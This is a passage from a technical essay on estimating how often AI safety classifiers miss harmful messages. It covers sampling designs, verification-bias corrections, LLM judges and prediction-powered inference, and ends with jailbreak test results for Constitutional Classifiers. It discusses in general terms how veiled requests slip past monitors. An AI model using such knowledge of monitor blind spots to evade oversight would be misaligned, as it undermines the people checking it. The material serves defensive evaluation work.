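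Suppose 900 of 1,000 synthetic benign messages look artificial and get a weight of 0.1, while the other 100 look real and get a weight of 9.1. The effective sample size is then about 121. A very accurate second classifier shrinks the effective sample because it gives almost all the weight to a few messages, and it may do so based on differences that don't affect the safety classifier. The developer can keep the effective sample larger by giving the second classifier only features that plausibly affect the safety classifier's errors, such as subject, length and the safety classifier's own score, but might leave out a feature that matters.

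Reweighting corrects only for changes in the mix of cases. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested this on a model that predicts which users will leave a service. Importance weighting estimated the model's performance accurately when the population of users had changed. It did worse than the study's baseline when a data fault had altered the activity records the model received but not users' actual behavior, and when several changes happened together.

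Optimal transport instead pairs each new record with a labelled old one and keeps the old label. It handled the data fault well, but did badly when users' behaviour had really changed, because less active users were now more likely to leave. Choosing between the methods requires knowing the cause of the shift, which the shifted records alone may not reveal.

### Where the synthetic set has no cases

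Reweighting can't correct for a kind of message that the test set doesn't contain. If 5% of benign traffic is in Hindi and the test set has no Hindi messages, q(x) is zero for those messages and the ratio in the formula is undefined. Lipton and colleagues explain that adapting to a new population is impossible in general because the old and new populations may not overlap.

The problem is easier if the deployment population is a new mixture of groups that were all in the original data. For that case, Pouget and colleagues suggest multicalibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities so that they are right on average overall and within each of many subgroups. A developer who generates some cases for every group that might appear in deployment is likewise trying to ensure that no deployment group is missing from the data.

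The average weight can show whether the test set is missing cases. If the test set covers all of deployment, the weights p(x)/q(x) average 1 over the test set. Suppose 990 of 1,000 synthetic messages have a weight of 0.01 and ten have a weight of 9. The average is then about 0.1, which suggests that about 90% of real traffic has no counterpart in the test set. Dividing by the sum of the weights, as the weighted FPR does, hides this shortfall, so the developer should check the average first. The average is only as reliable as the second classifier that produced the weights.

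Researchers sometimes exclude cases on purpose. In *Low-Shot Validation*, Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) use importance weights to estimate an image classifier's F1 score from fewer than 300 labelled images of a rare category. Because nearly all true examples score highly, the researchers label only the top-ranked images. They accept that this may leave out false negatives because it makes the F1 estimate much less variable. For a safety team that wants the FNR, the lowest-scoring harmful cases matter most.

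A developer who can estimate the size of the gap can at least limit the resulting error. If a share u of cases is of kinds the test lacks, and the error rate on the remaining cases is r, the overall rate must lie between

(1 − u)r and (1 − u)r + u

In the Hindi example, if the FPR on the other messages is 1%, the overall FPR is between 0.95% and 5.95%. For benign cases, u can be estimated from real traffic.

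### Why harmful cases usually can't be weighted this way

Weighting harmful cases requires knowing how often each kind of harmful message occurs in deployment, but unlabelled traffic contains too few harmful messages to show this.

Using weights from ordinary traffic instead can make the FNR estimate less accurate. For example, the earlier classifier misses 4% of blatant harmful messages and 36% of veiled ones, or 20% of an equal mix. A sample of traffic contains five blatant messages, five veiled ones, and 1,000 harmless questions on the same subjects as the veiled ones. A second classifier that works from subject and tone matches 1,005 of these messages to the synthetic veiled cases and only five to the blatant ones. If the test has equal numbers of each, the veiled cases get 201 times as much weight as the blatant ones. The weighted FNR is then 36% instead of 20%, because the weights also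 count the harmless questions.

Past incidents and user reports provide some real harmful cases, but people tend to find and report some kinds more than others. Weighting a synthetic set to match the known incidents would over-represent the kinds that are found and reported more often. This selection is separate from a shift in the population, and a study can have both. The simulations in *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) vary the strength of each.

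Without a usable sample, a developer can calculate how wrong the FNR could be under a stated assumption. Suppose every kind of harmful message is in the test, but in the wrong proportions, and that the largest correct weight is at most G times the smallest. In the worst case, all the missed messages should have had the largest weight and all the caught ones the smallest, which multiplies the odds of a miss by G. In the best case, it is the other way round. A measured FNR of 5.2% then gives these limits, before allowing for chance:

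| G | Lowest possible FNR | Highest possible FNR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 21.5% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 35.4% |

A G of 5 is not extreme. The generated questions for the Warsaw chatbot were off by a factor of 5 on thesis procedures, a harmless subject on which the developers had plenty of documents. If another 10% of harmful messages were of kinds missing from the test, the limits for a G of 5 would widen to about 1% and 29%.

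## How can missed cases be counted in real traffic?

The limits on the FNR are so wide because nobody knows which harmful messages people send, and the direct way to find out is to look for missed ones in real traffic. An operator who reviews only flagged messages can estimate precision well but not the FNR, because the missed messages are all in the unflagged traffic, which nobody has read.

### Verification bias

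Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors usually order a biopsy or another definitive test only when the result of a first test looks suspicious. Biesheuvel and colleagues note that this is sensible medicine but makes patient records a poor basis for measuring the first test's accuracy.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer:

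| Scan result | People | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 × 50/75 = 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 400 × 5/40 = 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan missed 5 of 55 cancers, an FNR of 9%. But doctors took biopsies from three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. If cancer was equally common in people with the same scan result who didn't have a biopsy, the scan missed 50 of about 117 cancers overall, an FNR of 43%. Under the same assumption, the FPR falls from 42% to 9%.

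Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. For a classifier, let N₀ be the number of unflagged items, m₀ the number of those that people review, and h₀ the number they find harmful. N₁, m₁ and h₁ are the same counts for flagged items. Then

missed = N₀ × h₀ / m₀

caught = N₁ × h₁ / m₁

FNR = missed / (missed + caught)

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* applies the same reasoning to three screening tests at once, which would suit a system with several filters.

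The correction assumes that, among items with the same classifier result, reviewers are as likely to read a harmful one as a benign one. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". It fails if reviewers open unflagged conversations mainly because a user complained. Those conversations are harmful more often than other unflagged ones, so the estimated number of misses is too high.

*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) shows how much the estimated FNR depends on this assumption. Of 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, only 471 had the definitive test for coronary artery disease. Counting only those 471 gives an FNR of 2.5%, and the Begg and Greenes correction raises it to 18%. Another method, which allows the choice of patients for the definitive test to depend on whether they have the disease, gives 29%.

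An analyst can also calculate how the estimate changes if the assumption is wrong. If, among patients with negative scans, doctors were twice as likely to verify those with the disease as those without it, the same data would give an FNR of about 10%. If they were half as likely, it would be 28%. An analyst can't tell from the patients' records which assumption is right.

Operators have an advantage over doctors because they can choose which unflagged items people read. If they choose these items at random, the assumption holds by design. However, a random sample may contain no missed cases.

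### When the sample contains no missed cases

Suppose a classifier processes 10 million conversations and flags 1,000, of which 950 prove harmful. Reviewers read 5,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations and find none harmful. The Begg and Greenes formula gives an FNR of zero. But the upper bound for zero errors is 0.06%, so up to about 6,000 of the unflagged conversations could be harmful. The FNR could therefore be as high as 6,000/6,950, or 86%.

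More reading narrows the range slowly:

| Unflagged conversations read, none harmful | Misses still possible | Highest FNR |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6,000 | 86% |
| 50,000 | 600 | 39% |
| 500,000 | 60 | 6% |

Finding a missed case by luck doesn't help much. If the classifier missed 250 conversations, an FNR of 21%, a sample of 5,000 would contain none of them 88% of the time, and the estimated FNR would be zero. If the sample contained one, it would count as 2,000 missed conversations, and the estimate would be 68%. With 5,000 reviews, no estimate between zero and 68% is possible.

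Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medical studies. In their example, one fewer cancer among the 40 biopsies of people with normal scans can lower the corrected FNR from 23% to 13%. They also describe a real study of a cervical cancer test that found no false negatives and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, or an FNR of zero. A single false negative would have raised the FNR to 30%.

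They then simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, 10% of them verified. The 95% intervals for the AUC contained the true value only 77% of the time. The intervals' reliability depends on how many missed cases the reviewers find, so verifying 60% of the people did not help when the simulation verified so few people with low test results that it almost never found a false negative.

### Reading where misses are likely

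Reviewers find more missed cases if they concentrate on the unflagged items most likely to be harmful. This doesn't bias the result if the operator knows how likely each item was to enter the sample.

One way to do this is to divide the unflagged traffic into bands by classifier score and draw a random sample from each. The estimate is

missed = sum over bands of (items in the band) × (harmful share of the band's sample)

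In the example of 10 million conversations, suppose 20,000 of the unflagged ones score just below the threshold. The operator uses half of the 5,000 reviews on this band, and reviewers find 25 harmful conversations among those 2,500. That implies about 200 missed cases in the band, with a 95% interval of roughly 130 to 295. The FNR is therefore at least 12%. A simple random sample of the same size would almost certainly not have shown this.

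As in stratified testing, the best number of reviews for a band depends on the band's size and standard deviation. The operator doesn't know the standard deviations in advance but can estimate them roughly from a small pilot sample of each band.

#### Moderation recall under the Digital Services Act

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) proposes this method for meeting a legal duty. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues argue that it should mean precision and recall, because a filter can have high ordinary accuracy and still miss most toxic content. They tested a crude ten-keyword filter on 1.7 million news comments, of which 5.9% were toxic. Its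 accuracy was nearly 95%, but it missed two-thirds of the toxic comments.

To estimate recall, a platform needs the share of visible content that breaks the rules. This is the false omission rate (FOR), though Wei and colleagues call it the "false negative rate". Estimating it to within a fifth of its value from a random sample takes about 9,500 labels if the share is 1% and 96,000 if it is 0.1%. Wei and colleagues instead trained a separate model to score the comments, divided them into equal-sized bands by score, and used a pilot sample to decide how many to read in each band. On the news comments, this cut the number of labels by up to half.

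They then tried the method on personal attacks in six Reddit forums, reading 400 visible comments from each. In r/politics, 28 of the 400 were attacks, and the estimated recall of moderation was 10%. In r/legaladvice, 6 were attacks, and the estimated recall was 84%. Both recall estimates are upper limits because the researchers could not see the removed comments and counted all of them as attacks. But moderators of r/legaladvice also remove many comments for being off topic.

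The published confidence intervals also look far too narrow. For r/legaladvice, the study's interval for the share of attacks is 1.25% to 1.75%, within 17% of the estimate. But by the study's own calculation, getting within 20% would take about 5,000 labels, over twelve times the 400 it had. With 400 labels, the interval for recall should be roughly 76% to 94%, but the published interval is 81% to 86%.

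The method would also need changes for a much rarer harm, and a narrow top band would work better than equal bands. If an operator divided 10 million conversations into eight equal bands, the top band would hold about 1.25 million, and the 20,000 conversations near the threshold would make up only 1.6% of it.

The law leaves other choices open, such as whether to judge content by national law or by the platform's own rules. Wei and colleagues also consider measuring recall only on content that users reported. That might show how well a platform handles complaints, but it would bring back verification bias, because harmful posts that nobody reported wouldn't count as misses.

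#### Importance sampling and the combination

Instead of using bands, an operator can give every item its own chance of selection. If each draw picks item i with probability qᵢ, and zᵢ is 1 when the reviewer finds the item harmful and 0 otherwise, then after n draws

missed = (1/n) × sum over reviewed items of zᵢ / qᵢ

An item with ten times the chance of selection counts a tenth as much. In Poms and colleagues' formula, the best selection probability qᵢ for an unflagged item is proportional to the square root of its chance of being harmful. An item with a 1% chance of being harmful should be selected ten times as often as one with a 0.01% chance. Nobody knows these chances of harm exactly, so Poms and colleagues start with ten labels, use them to recalibrate the classifier's scores, draw a larger batch, and repeat.

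Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), both at Amazon, combine the two methods in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. They divide the traffic into strata, use importance sampling within each, and add up the results. They compare the designs on six datasets by relative efficiency, the mean squared error of a simple random sample divided by that of the design. A relative efficiency of 2 means that a simple random sample would need about twice as many labels for the same precision.

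| Dataset | Share of wrong predictions | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.0% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| | | 1,400 | 0.99 | 7.82 | 9.27 |
| Breast cancer records | 2.5% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 18.8% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| | | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Digits (a smaller digit set) | 3.8% | 40 | not given | 2.28 | 2.52 |
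| | | 80 | not given | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Credit default | 18.9% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Proprietary records | 0.4% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| | | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

The combination did best of the three methods in seven of the ten comparisons and lost to importance sampling in the other three. Of those losses, only the one on Digits, with 80 labels, is clearly larger than the margin of error, and some of the wins are also within that margin. On MNIST, a version of importance sampling that updated its probabilities as labels came in did better still, reaching 12.8 with 1,400 labels. The combination is useful mainly because it limits the damage from bad scores. On the breast cancer records, importance sampling alone was slightly worse than random sampling, and adding strata more than made up for the difference.

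These results are less encouraging for the FNR because the study estimated the overall error rate. On MNIST, the errors were presumably concentrated among images the classifier labeled with low confidence, so sampling by uncertainty found them quickly. A safety classifier may label a veiled request harmless with high confidence, so this method could miss it.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also give each stratum labels in proportion to its size. If an operator used score bands as the strata, only ten of the 5,000 reviews would go to the 20,000 conversations near the threshold.

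### Harmful items with low scores

The operator in the example has 2,500 reviews left for the other 9,979,000 unflagged conversations. If reviewers find nothing harmful in that sample, there could still be up to 12,000 misses among those conversations, and the FNR lies between 12% and 93%, compared with 0 to 86% from the simple random sample. Concentrating reviews on the high scores raised the lower limit, but it also raised the upper limit because fewer reviews went to the rest.

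Importance sampling has the same weakness. An item with a very low score is unlikely to be selected, so if one is selected and turns out to be harmful, it gets a very large weight. In the two-band design, each low-scoring conversation that someone reads represents about 4,000 others. Finding one harmful conversation among those read would raise the estimated FNR from 17% to about 81%.

Both designs use the score to predict where the misses are, but the score is wrong for a harmful conversation that scores 0.02. A different signal may do better, such as a second model trained on different data, user reports, or a later ban on the account. The operator can put the conversations that such a signal flags in a separate stratum and sample from it at random. Wei and colleagues point out that choosing strata with a poor model wastes labels but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still decide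 which conversations are harmful.

Each useful signal moves some missed cases out of the huge remainder into a group small enough to search. Harmful conversations that no signal picks out stay in the remainder, and only the slow reading described in the earlier table can establish an upper limit on how many there are.

### When the labeller makes mistakes

All these calculations assume that reviewers are always right. When harm is rare, benign messages mislabelled as harmful can greatly inflate the estimated FNR. For example, suppose a classifier with an FNR of 5% and an FPR of 1% processes 100,000 messages, 100 of them harmful. A reviewer reads every message and recognises all the harmful ones, but also marks 1% of the benign ones as harmful, independently of the classifier's decisions.

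| What the message really is | Labelled harmful | Of those, let through by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 5 |
| Benign | 999 | 989 |
| Total | 1,099 | 994 |

The apparent FNR is 994/1,099, or 90%. In a balanced test of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign messages, the same labeller would wrongly mark only ten benign messages as harmful, and the apparent FNR would be about 6%.

If the labeller marks a share s of harmful items and a share f of benign ones as harmful, then

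apparent FNR = [π s FNR + (1 − π) f (1 − FPR)] / [π s + (1 − π) f]

At a prevalence of 0.1%, keeping the apparent FNR below 6% would require a labeller who wrongly marks no more than about one benign message in 90,000 as harmful. Labelling errors also distort estimates from samples of traffic. In the example of 10 million conversations, a labeller with a 1% error rate would report about 50 misses among 5,000 harmless conversations. Scaled up to all the traffic, that would be 100,000 misses and an apparent FNR of 99%.

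#### Second review

The protection that takes the least work is to have a second person check every message the first reviewer labelled harmful, which in the example is 1,099 messages instead of 100,000. If the second reviewer also wrongly marks 1% of benign messages, and the two make their mistakes independently, about ten benign messages are still labelled harmful and the apparent FNR falls to 14%. A third review lowers it to 5.1%.

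Real reviewers tend to misjudge the same messages, such as satire or a quotation from an abusive post. If the second reviewer repeated half of the first one's mistakes, the apparent false negative rate would still be 83%. A written rule for judging such messages would probably help more than a third reviewer with the same instructions.

The second review has to cover the flagged messages as well as the apparent misses. Otherwise, benign messages that were wrongly flagged still count as catches, and the FNR comes out too low. Reviewers also shouldn't know what the classifier decided. In Biesheuvel and colleagues' study of blood clots, for example, the person doing the ultrasound scan did not know the blood test result.

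A second review of this kind can't find harmful messages that the first labeller called benign, and neither could the HaloGuard developers' review of their classifier's failures.

#### Correcting for measured error

An operator can also measure the labeller's error rates on items with trusted labels and use the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct the count. In the formula, s and f replace the TPR and FPR, and the share of unflagged items that the labeller marks as harmful replaces the flag rate.

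Lee and colleagues developed their version for LLM judges, language models that do the labelling. They show that the raw rate is too high whenever the true share is below f / (f + 1 − s). For a judge that misses 10% of harmful items (s = 0.9) and wrongly marks 1% of benign ones (f = 0.01), this threshold is about 9%. The share of harmful items in unflagged traffic is normally far lower.

The confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. The calculation adds one error and one correct answer to each count, so a judge that made no mistakes on 1,000 benign items is treated as having made one in 1,002. The formula assumes the human labels are correct, so it doesn't adjust for mistakes in them.

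As with the Texas crash reports, the correction works much better where harm is common. Suppose the operator tests the labeller on 10,000 benign messages and finds 100 errors, so f is between about 0.8% and 1.2%. In the example of 100,000 messages, the labeller marks 1.005% of the unflagged ones as harmful. After the correction, the number of misses could be anywhere from zero to about 200, and the FNR from zero to 68%. In the band just below the threshold, where 1% of conversations are actually harmful, the same range of f gives roughly 160 to 240 misses, before allowing for sampling error.

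Fiedler recommends reporting a judge's J (s − f) before trusting a corrected result. Halving J roughly quadruples the variance of the corrected estimate. But when harm is rare, even a J as high as 0.99, like that of the labeller in the example, isn't enough.

Fiedler also recommends checking whether J is the same in each group before using one set of error rates for both, because of failures like the one on biology questions described earlier. In Fiedler's simulations, prediction-powered inference, which corrects the judge with human labels from each group, worked better when J differed between the groups.

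For the FNR, the two groups are the flagged and the unflagged items. A judge, like the classifier, is likely to find veiled harmful messages harder to recognise, so its s is probably lower on the unflagged items. Even a small difference in s can reverse a comparison. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a judge recognises 90% of good outputs and 95% of bad ones. If it recognises three percentage points fewer of a new system's good outputs, a real improvement of 2 points looks like a decline of 0.25 points. Scoring more live traffic doesn't remove this error, but human labels from both groups can measure or limit it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead includes the judge's TPR and FPR in the estimation, and one version lets them vary between strata.

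It is safer to use an LLM judge to choose which conversations people read than to let it supply the final labels. A judge with a false positive rate (f) of 0.1% would wrongly mark about 10,000 of the 10 million conversations. That many errors would make its labels useless for counting misses, but the marked conversations would form a stratum small enough for people to read in full. The judge's false alarms would then take up reading time without adding to the estimated FNR.

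### The limits set by privacy

All of these designs require people to read conversations that the classifier did not flag. In the example, 95% of flagged conversations are harmful, but to bring the upper limit on the FNR down to 6%, reviewers would have to read half a million conversations, nearly all of them innocent. Even Wei and colleagues, who used only public posts, needed a legal basis under the EU's data protection law, and relied partly on its provisions for scientific research. A company may find it harder to justify reading private conversations to check its own product.

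An LLM judge inside the protected system could read the conversations and release only the counts, much as Levit and colleagues' monitoring system releases only tags. But people must still label real conversations to measure the judge's error rates. If the company measures those rates on synthetic conversations instead, it has to assume they are the same on real ones.

A company could also read only the conversations of users who consent. That would be easier to defend, but the sample would violate the assumption behind the Begg and Greenes correction, since someone planning an attack is unlikely to volunteer. If people who send harmful messages consent half as often as everyone else, the estimated number of misses will be about half the true number, and recruiting more volunteers won't correct the error.

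## How can synthetic cases and real data be combined in one estimate?

An operator whose staff can read only a few hundred real messages may also have a model's labels for thousands of other real messages, or thousands of messages that a model wrote. Both are called "synthetic data", but they need different methods, and most of the theory covers only the labels. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses the term for labels that a model gave to real images, proteins and chatbot answers. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (Byun, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) calls such labels "proxies" and keeps "fully synthetic" for cases where a model produced both the text and its labels.

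### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Suppose a classifier has sorted 20,500 real messages and the operator wants its overall error rate. People check its decisions on 500 messages chosen at random, and a judge model checks all 20,500.

1. On the 20,000 messages that nobody read, the judge finds errors in 3.0%.
2. On the other 500, the judge finds errors in 3.2% and people find them in 4.4%, so the judge's figure is 1.2 percentage points too low.
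3. Adding the 1.2 points to the 3.0% gives a corrected error rate of 4.2%.

This is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The large sample makes the estimate precise, and the small one removes the judge's bias. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen formula, PPI doesn't take the judge's error rates from another dataset or divide by a difference that may be close to zero.

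A later version adds a weight, λ, for how far to rely on the judge. Write Y for a person's verdict on a message and f for the judge's, each 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, with n messages that people checked and N that only the judge did. Then

estimate = λ × (mean of f over the N) + mean of (Y − λf) over the n

variance = λ² Var(f) / N + Var(Y − λf) / n

With λ = 1 this is the calculation above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The variance is smallest when

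λ = Cov(Y, f) / [Var(f) × (1 + n/N)]

The three percentages in the example don't reveal how good the judge is. It found 16 errors among the 500 messages and people found 22, but the two lists might overlap a lot or very little:

| | Judge finds 14 of the 22 | Judge finds 4 of the 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate with λ = 1 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Standard error with λ = 1 | 0.64 points | 1.10 points |
| Best λ | 0.84 | 0.21 |
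| Standard error with the best λ | 0.63 points | 0.90 points |
| Human labels needed for the same precision | about 1,060 | about 520 |

An estimate from the 500 human labels alone has a standard error of 0.92 points. Adding the better judge improves precision about as much as doubling the number of human labels would. Adding the worse judge barely improves it, and an operator who trusted that judge fully would get a less precise estimate than one who ignored it.

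For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased if the n messages and the N messages come from the same population. Boyeau and colleagues warn that their guarantees fail otherwise, although they derive a version that allows for covariate shift. An operator that is not allowed to let staff read private messages therefore can't simply have them label synthetic ones instead. If people label 500 synthetic messages, and the judge makes no mistakes on those because they are clear-cut, the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 3.0%.

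### How much the judge's labels add

*AutoEval Done Right*, which first appeared in 2024, applied PPI to the evaluation of AI models. Boyeau and colleagues hid most of the human labels in existing datasets, estimated performance from the rest, and compared the results with the full data. For five image classifiers, using each classifier's own confidence as the judge raised the effective sample size by about 50%. The gain was similar for models that predict how mutations affect a protein, although the plain method with λ = 1 did worse there than the human labels alone. For 20 chatbots, with GPT-4o-mini predicting which of two answers people would prefer, the gain was 20% to 25%. With gains of this size, 500 human labels combined with the judge's predictions would give an estimate about as precise as 600 to 750 human labels alone.

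Those experiments used a few hundred labels or more. With fewer, the method can increase the error. Eyre and Madras (2024) found this in *Regression for the Mean* when they estimated how often language models refuse a request. PPI with an estimated λ cut the error by about 30% for some models but increased it by up to 20% for others. The operator has to estimate λ from the same few labels, and a noisy λ makes the final estimate noisier.

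Eyre and Madras attribute the problem partly to judges whose verdicts hardly vary, because the formula for λ divides by Var(f). Verdicts hardly vary when a judge looks for something rare. If the judge marks 3.2% of messages and people label only 50, about one sample in five contains no marked message, and λ is undefined. Another third of samples contain exactly one, and λ comes out near 1 if the person agrees with the judge about that message and near 0 if not. Eyre and Madras add a constant to Var(f), which pulls λ towards zero. In a case where the ordinary method did 20% worse than human labels alone, their method did 10% better than human labels alone.

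*Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) presents R-AutoEval+, a method for testing whether an error rate is below a target, with a guarantee that also holds for small samples. The test is like a gambler who starts with one coin and bets on each labelled item in turn that the rate is below the target. It approves the model only if the gambler reaches 20 coins, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening if the rate is really above the target. Several versions of the bet rely on the judge to different degrees, and the method gives more weight to those that have won most so far. In a simulation, most of the weight went to versions that relied almost fully on the judge when it was right 99% of the time, and to versions that ignored it when it was right 70% of the time.

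Park and colleagues used R-AutoEval+, which combines human labels with those of an automated judge, to choose the smallest compressed language model that still performed well enough. They had 100 to 300 human-labelled questions. The method could approve smaller models than a test on human labels alone when the judge was good, and it did about as well as that test when the judge was poor. They also prove that it needs no more human labels on average than that test, but the proof only covers cases where the operator demands a very low risk of wrongly approving a model.

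These methods still need real harmful cases. With human labels alone, the betting test needs at least 59 of them, and the classifier must catch every one, to approve an FNR below 5%. A judge could reduce that number only if it had other real harmful messages to label, and Park and colleagues list the need for real unlabelled data as a limitation. Unflagged traffic doesn't provide a supply of such messages. If people read 5,000 unflagged conversations and find nothing harmful, the covariance in the formula is zero, so λ is zero and PPI returns the human reviewers' estimate of no misses.

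### Adding cases that a model wrote

Suppose a developer has 50 real harmful messages, of which the classifier misses 6 (12%), and 10,000 synthetic ones, of which it misses 520 (5.2%). The real messages alone give a 95% interval of about 5% to 24%. Pooling all the messages gives an FNR of 5.2% and an interval of 4.8% to 5.7%. This interval is narrow only because the calculation treats each synthetic message as a random draw from real harmful traffic. The review *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) warns that such pooling can bias an analysis and make its intervals invalid.

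Giving the synthetic messages less weight doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate depends on the weight chosen. The pooled FNR is 8.6% if all 10,000 together count as much as 50 real messages, and 6.6% if they count as much as 200. The right weight depends on how far the synthetic FNR is from the real one, which is what the developer is trying to find out.

Copying the PPI method doesn't help either. The real FNR is 6.8 points above the synthetic FNR of 5.2%, so adding the difference back gives the real FNR of 12% again, and the synthetic messages have no effect on the estimate. PPI gains precision because the person and the judge look at the same messages, so their verdicts tend to be correlated. Unrelated synthetic messages have no such correlation with the 50 real ones.

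#### Pairing each synthetic case with a real one

Byun and colleagues create the connection by generating each synthetic text from one real text. If the classifier tends to miss a synthetic "twin" whenever it misses the original, the twins can serve as a control variate, meaning a quantity that varies with the one of interest and whose average is easier to pin down. The estimate is

FNR = FNR on the real cases − λ × (FNR on their twins − FNR on a large set of other twins)

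Suppose the classifier misses 8% of the twins of the 50 real messages, but 11% of twins made from thousands of other real harmful messages. The 50 were then probably a little easier than average, so with λ = 0.5, the estimate rises from 12% to 13.5%.

A security team could do the same with a simulator by re-creating each of 50 real intrusions and running its detector on both the real and the simulated logs. The simulation may be too easy or too hard, because any constant error cancels in the subtraction. What matters is how closely the two sets of results correlate. With the best λ and an unlimited supply of other twins, the variance shrinks by a factor of one minus the squared correlation:

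| Correlation between real and synthetic results | Number of real cases that 50 are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 55 |
| 0.6 | 78 |
| 0.8 | 139 |
| 0.9 | 263 |

Byun and colleagues' own estimator is more general. It fits one set of parameters to the real data and separate ones to the synthetic data, then uses the correlations between their errors to choose the weights. They show that uninformative synthetic data does no harm when the sample is large, but this is less reassuring with 50 real cases, because the method has to estimate most of those correlations from the labelled real items, as PPI has to estimate λ.

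#### Why more synthetic cases don't settle the FNR

The table's figures depend on having thousands of other real harmful messages from which to make twins. Byun and colleagues study questions such as the politeness of online requests, for which many unlabelled real texts exist. A safety team also has plenty of unlabelled traffic, but twins made from ordinary traffic are nearly all benign, so they don't help estimate how many harmful messages the classifier misses.

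The team could instead generate many variants of the same 50 harmful messages. If the outcomes of two variants of the same message have a correlation of 0.5, the formula given earlier for variants of one seed makes ten variants of each message equivalent to about 91 independent messages. A thousand variants of each are equivalent to just under 100, and adding more can't raise the total above 100. Extra variants give a more accurate estimate of how the classifier handles those 50 requests, but the next 50 that real people send may be quite different. Even the figure of 100 assumes that rewording a message doesn't make it easier or harder to catch.

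### Learning the gap from other harms

A developer with no real cases of a new harm may have real and synthetic results for older ones. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) shows how to use those results. Drawing conclusions about a real population from synthetic samples requires an assumption that links the two. The paper assumes that the new task (here, the new harm) is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning roughly that the tasks came in a random order and any of them could have been the new one.

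Tan and Zrnic tested the idea on surveys. They had a GPT model imitate Americans rating how warmly they felt towards various groups, and used 33 results from an earlier wave of a real survey to learn how much the synthetic answers tended to differ from real ones. Intervals that treated the synthetic answers as real were much too narrow and missed the true averages. Intervals widened to allow for this error covered the true averages about as often as the 85% target.

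Suppose a synthetic test for a new harm gives an FNR of 5.2%, with an interval of 4.8% to 5.6%. The developer knows both the synthetic and real FNRs for 19 older harms, and the real FNR was at most 9 points above the synthetic one. If the new harm is exchangeable with the old ones, there is a one in 20 chance that its gap is the largest of the 20. The real FNR for the new harm is therefore probably no higher than 14.6%, which is the top of the interval plus 9 points. With fewer than 19 older harms, the method gives no finite bound at that level of confidence. When the real FNRs for older harms come from a few dozen cases each, the gaps are uncertain and the bound has to be looser.

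Exchangeability is doubtful for harms, because the harms with many real cases are likely to be the ones people find easily. A harm with no real cases may be new, or the classifier and the reviewers may both overlook it. Tan and Zrnic's method can give more weight to the most similar past tasks, but the developer has to judge how similar they are. Tan and Zrnic also show how much of the guarantee remains as the assumption weakens.

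Tan and Zrnic also describe a method by Huang and colleagues that uses fewer synthetic answers, so that the ordinary margin of error becomes wide enough to cover the usual gap between synthetic and real results. The number used measures how many real people's answers would be as informative as the model's. In the earlier example, an interval centred on 5.2% would reach 12% only if the 10,000 synthetic messages counted as about 40.

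### FPR from real traffic, FNR from constructed cases

Developers of safety classifiers often don't combine synthetic and real data in one formula. They measure the FPR on real traffic, which is almost all benign, and the FNR on harmful cases constructed by people or models. Anthropic did this when testing its coding-agent classifier and in its work on Constitutional Classifiers. Constitutional Classifiers filter a Claude model's inputs and outputs, and developers train them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

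*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a version of the classifiers that covered chemical weapons. The model with classifiers blocked over 95% of constructed attack prompts, compared with 14% for the same model without them. On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

The attack figure comes from thousands of prompts, including 5,681 built with techniques absent from the training data, but they all pursued the same ten questions. Chance would account for an error of only about half a percentage point if the outcomes were independent. With a correlation of just 0.05 between the outcomes of any two prompts about the same question, the 5,681 prompts would give only as much information as about 190 independent ones. Ten questions are also a small sample of what a person might want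 to know about chemical weapons, however many ways they are asked.

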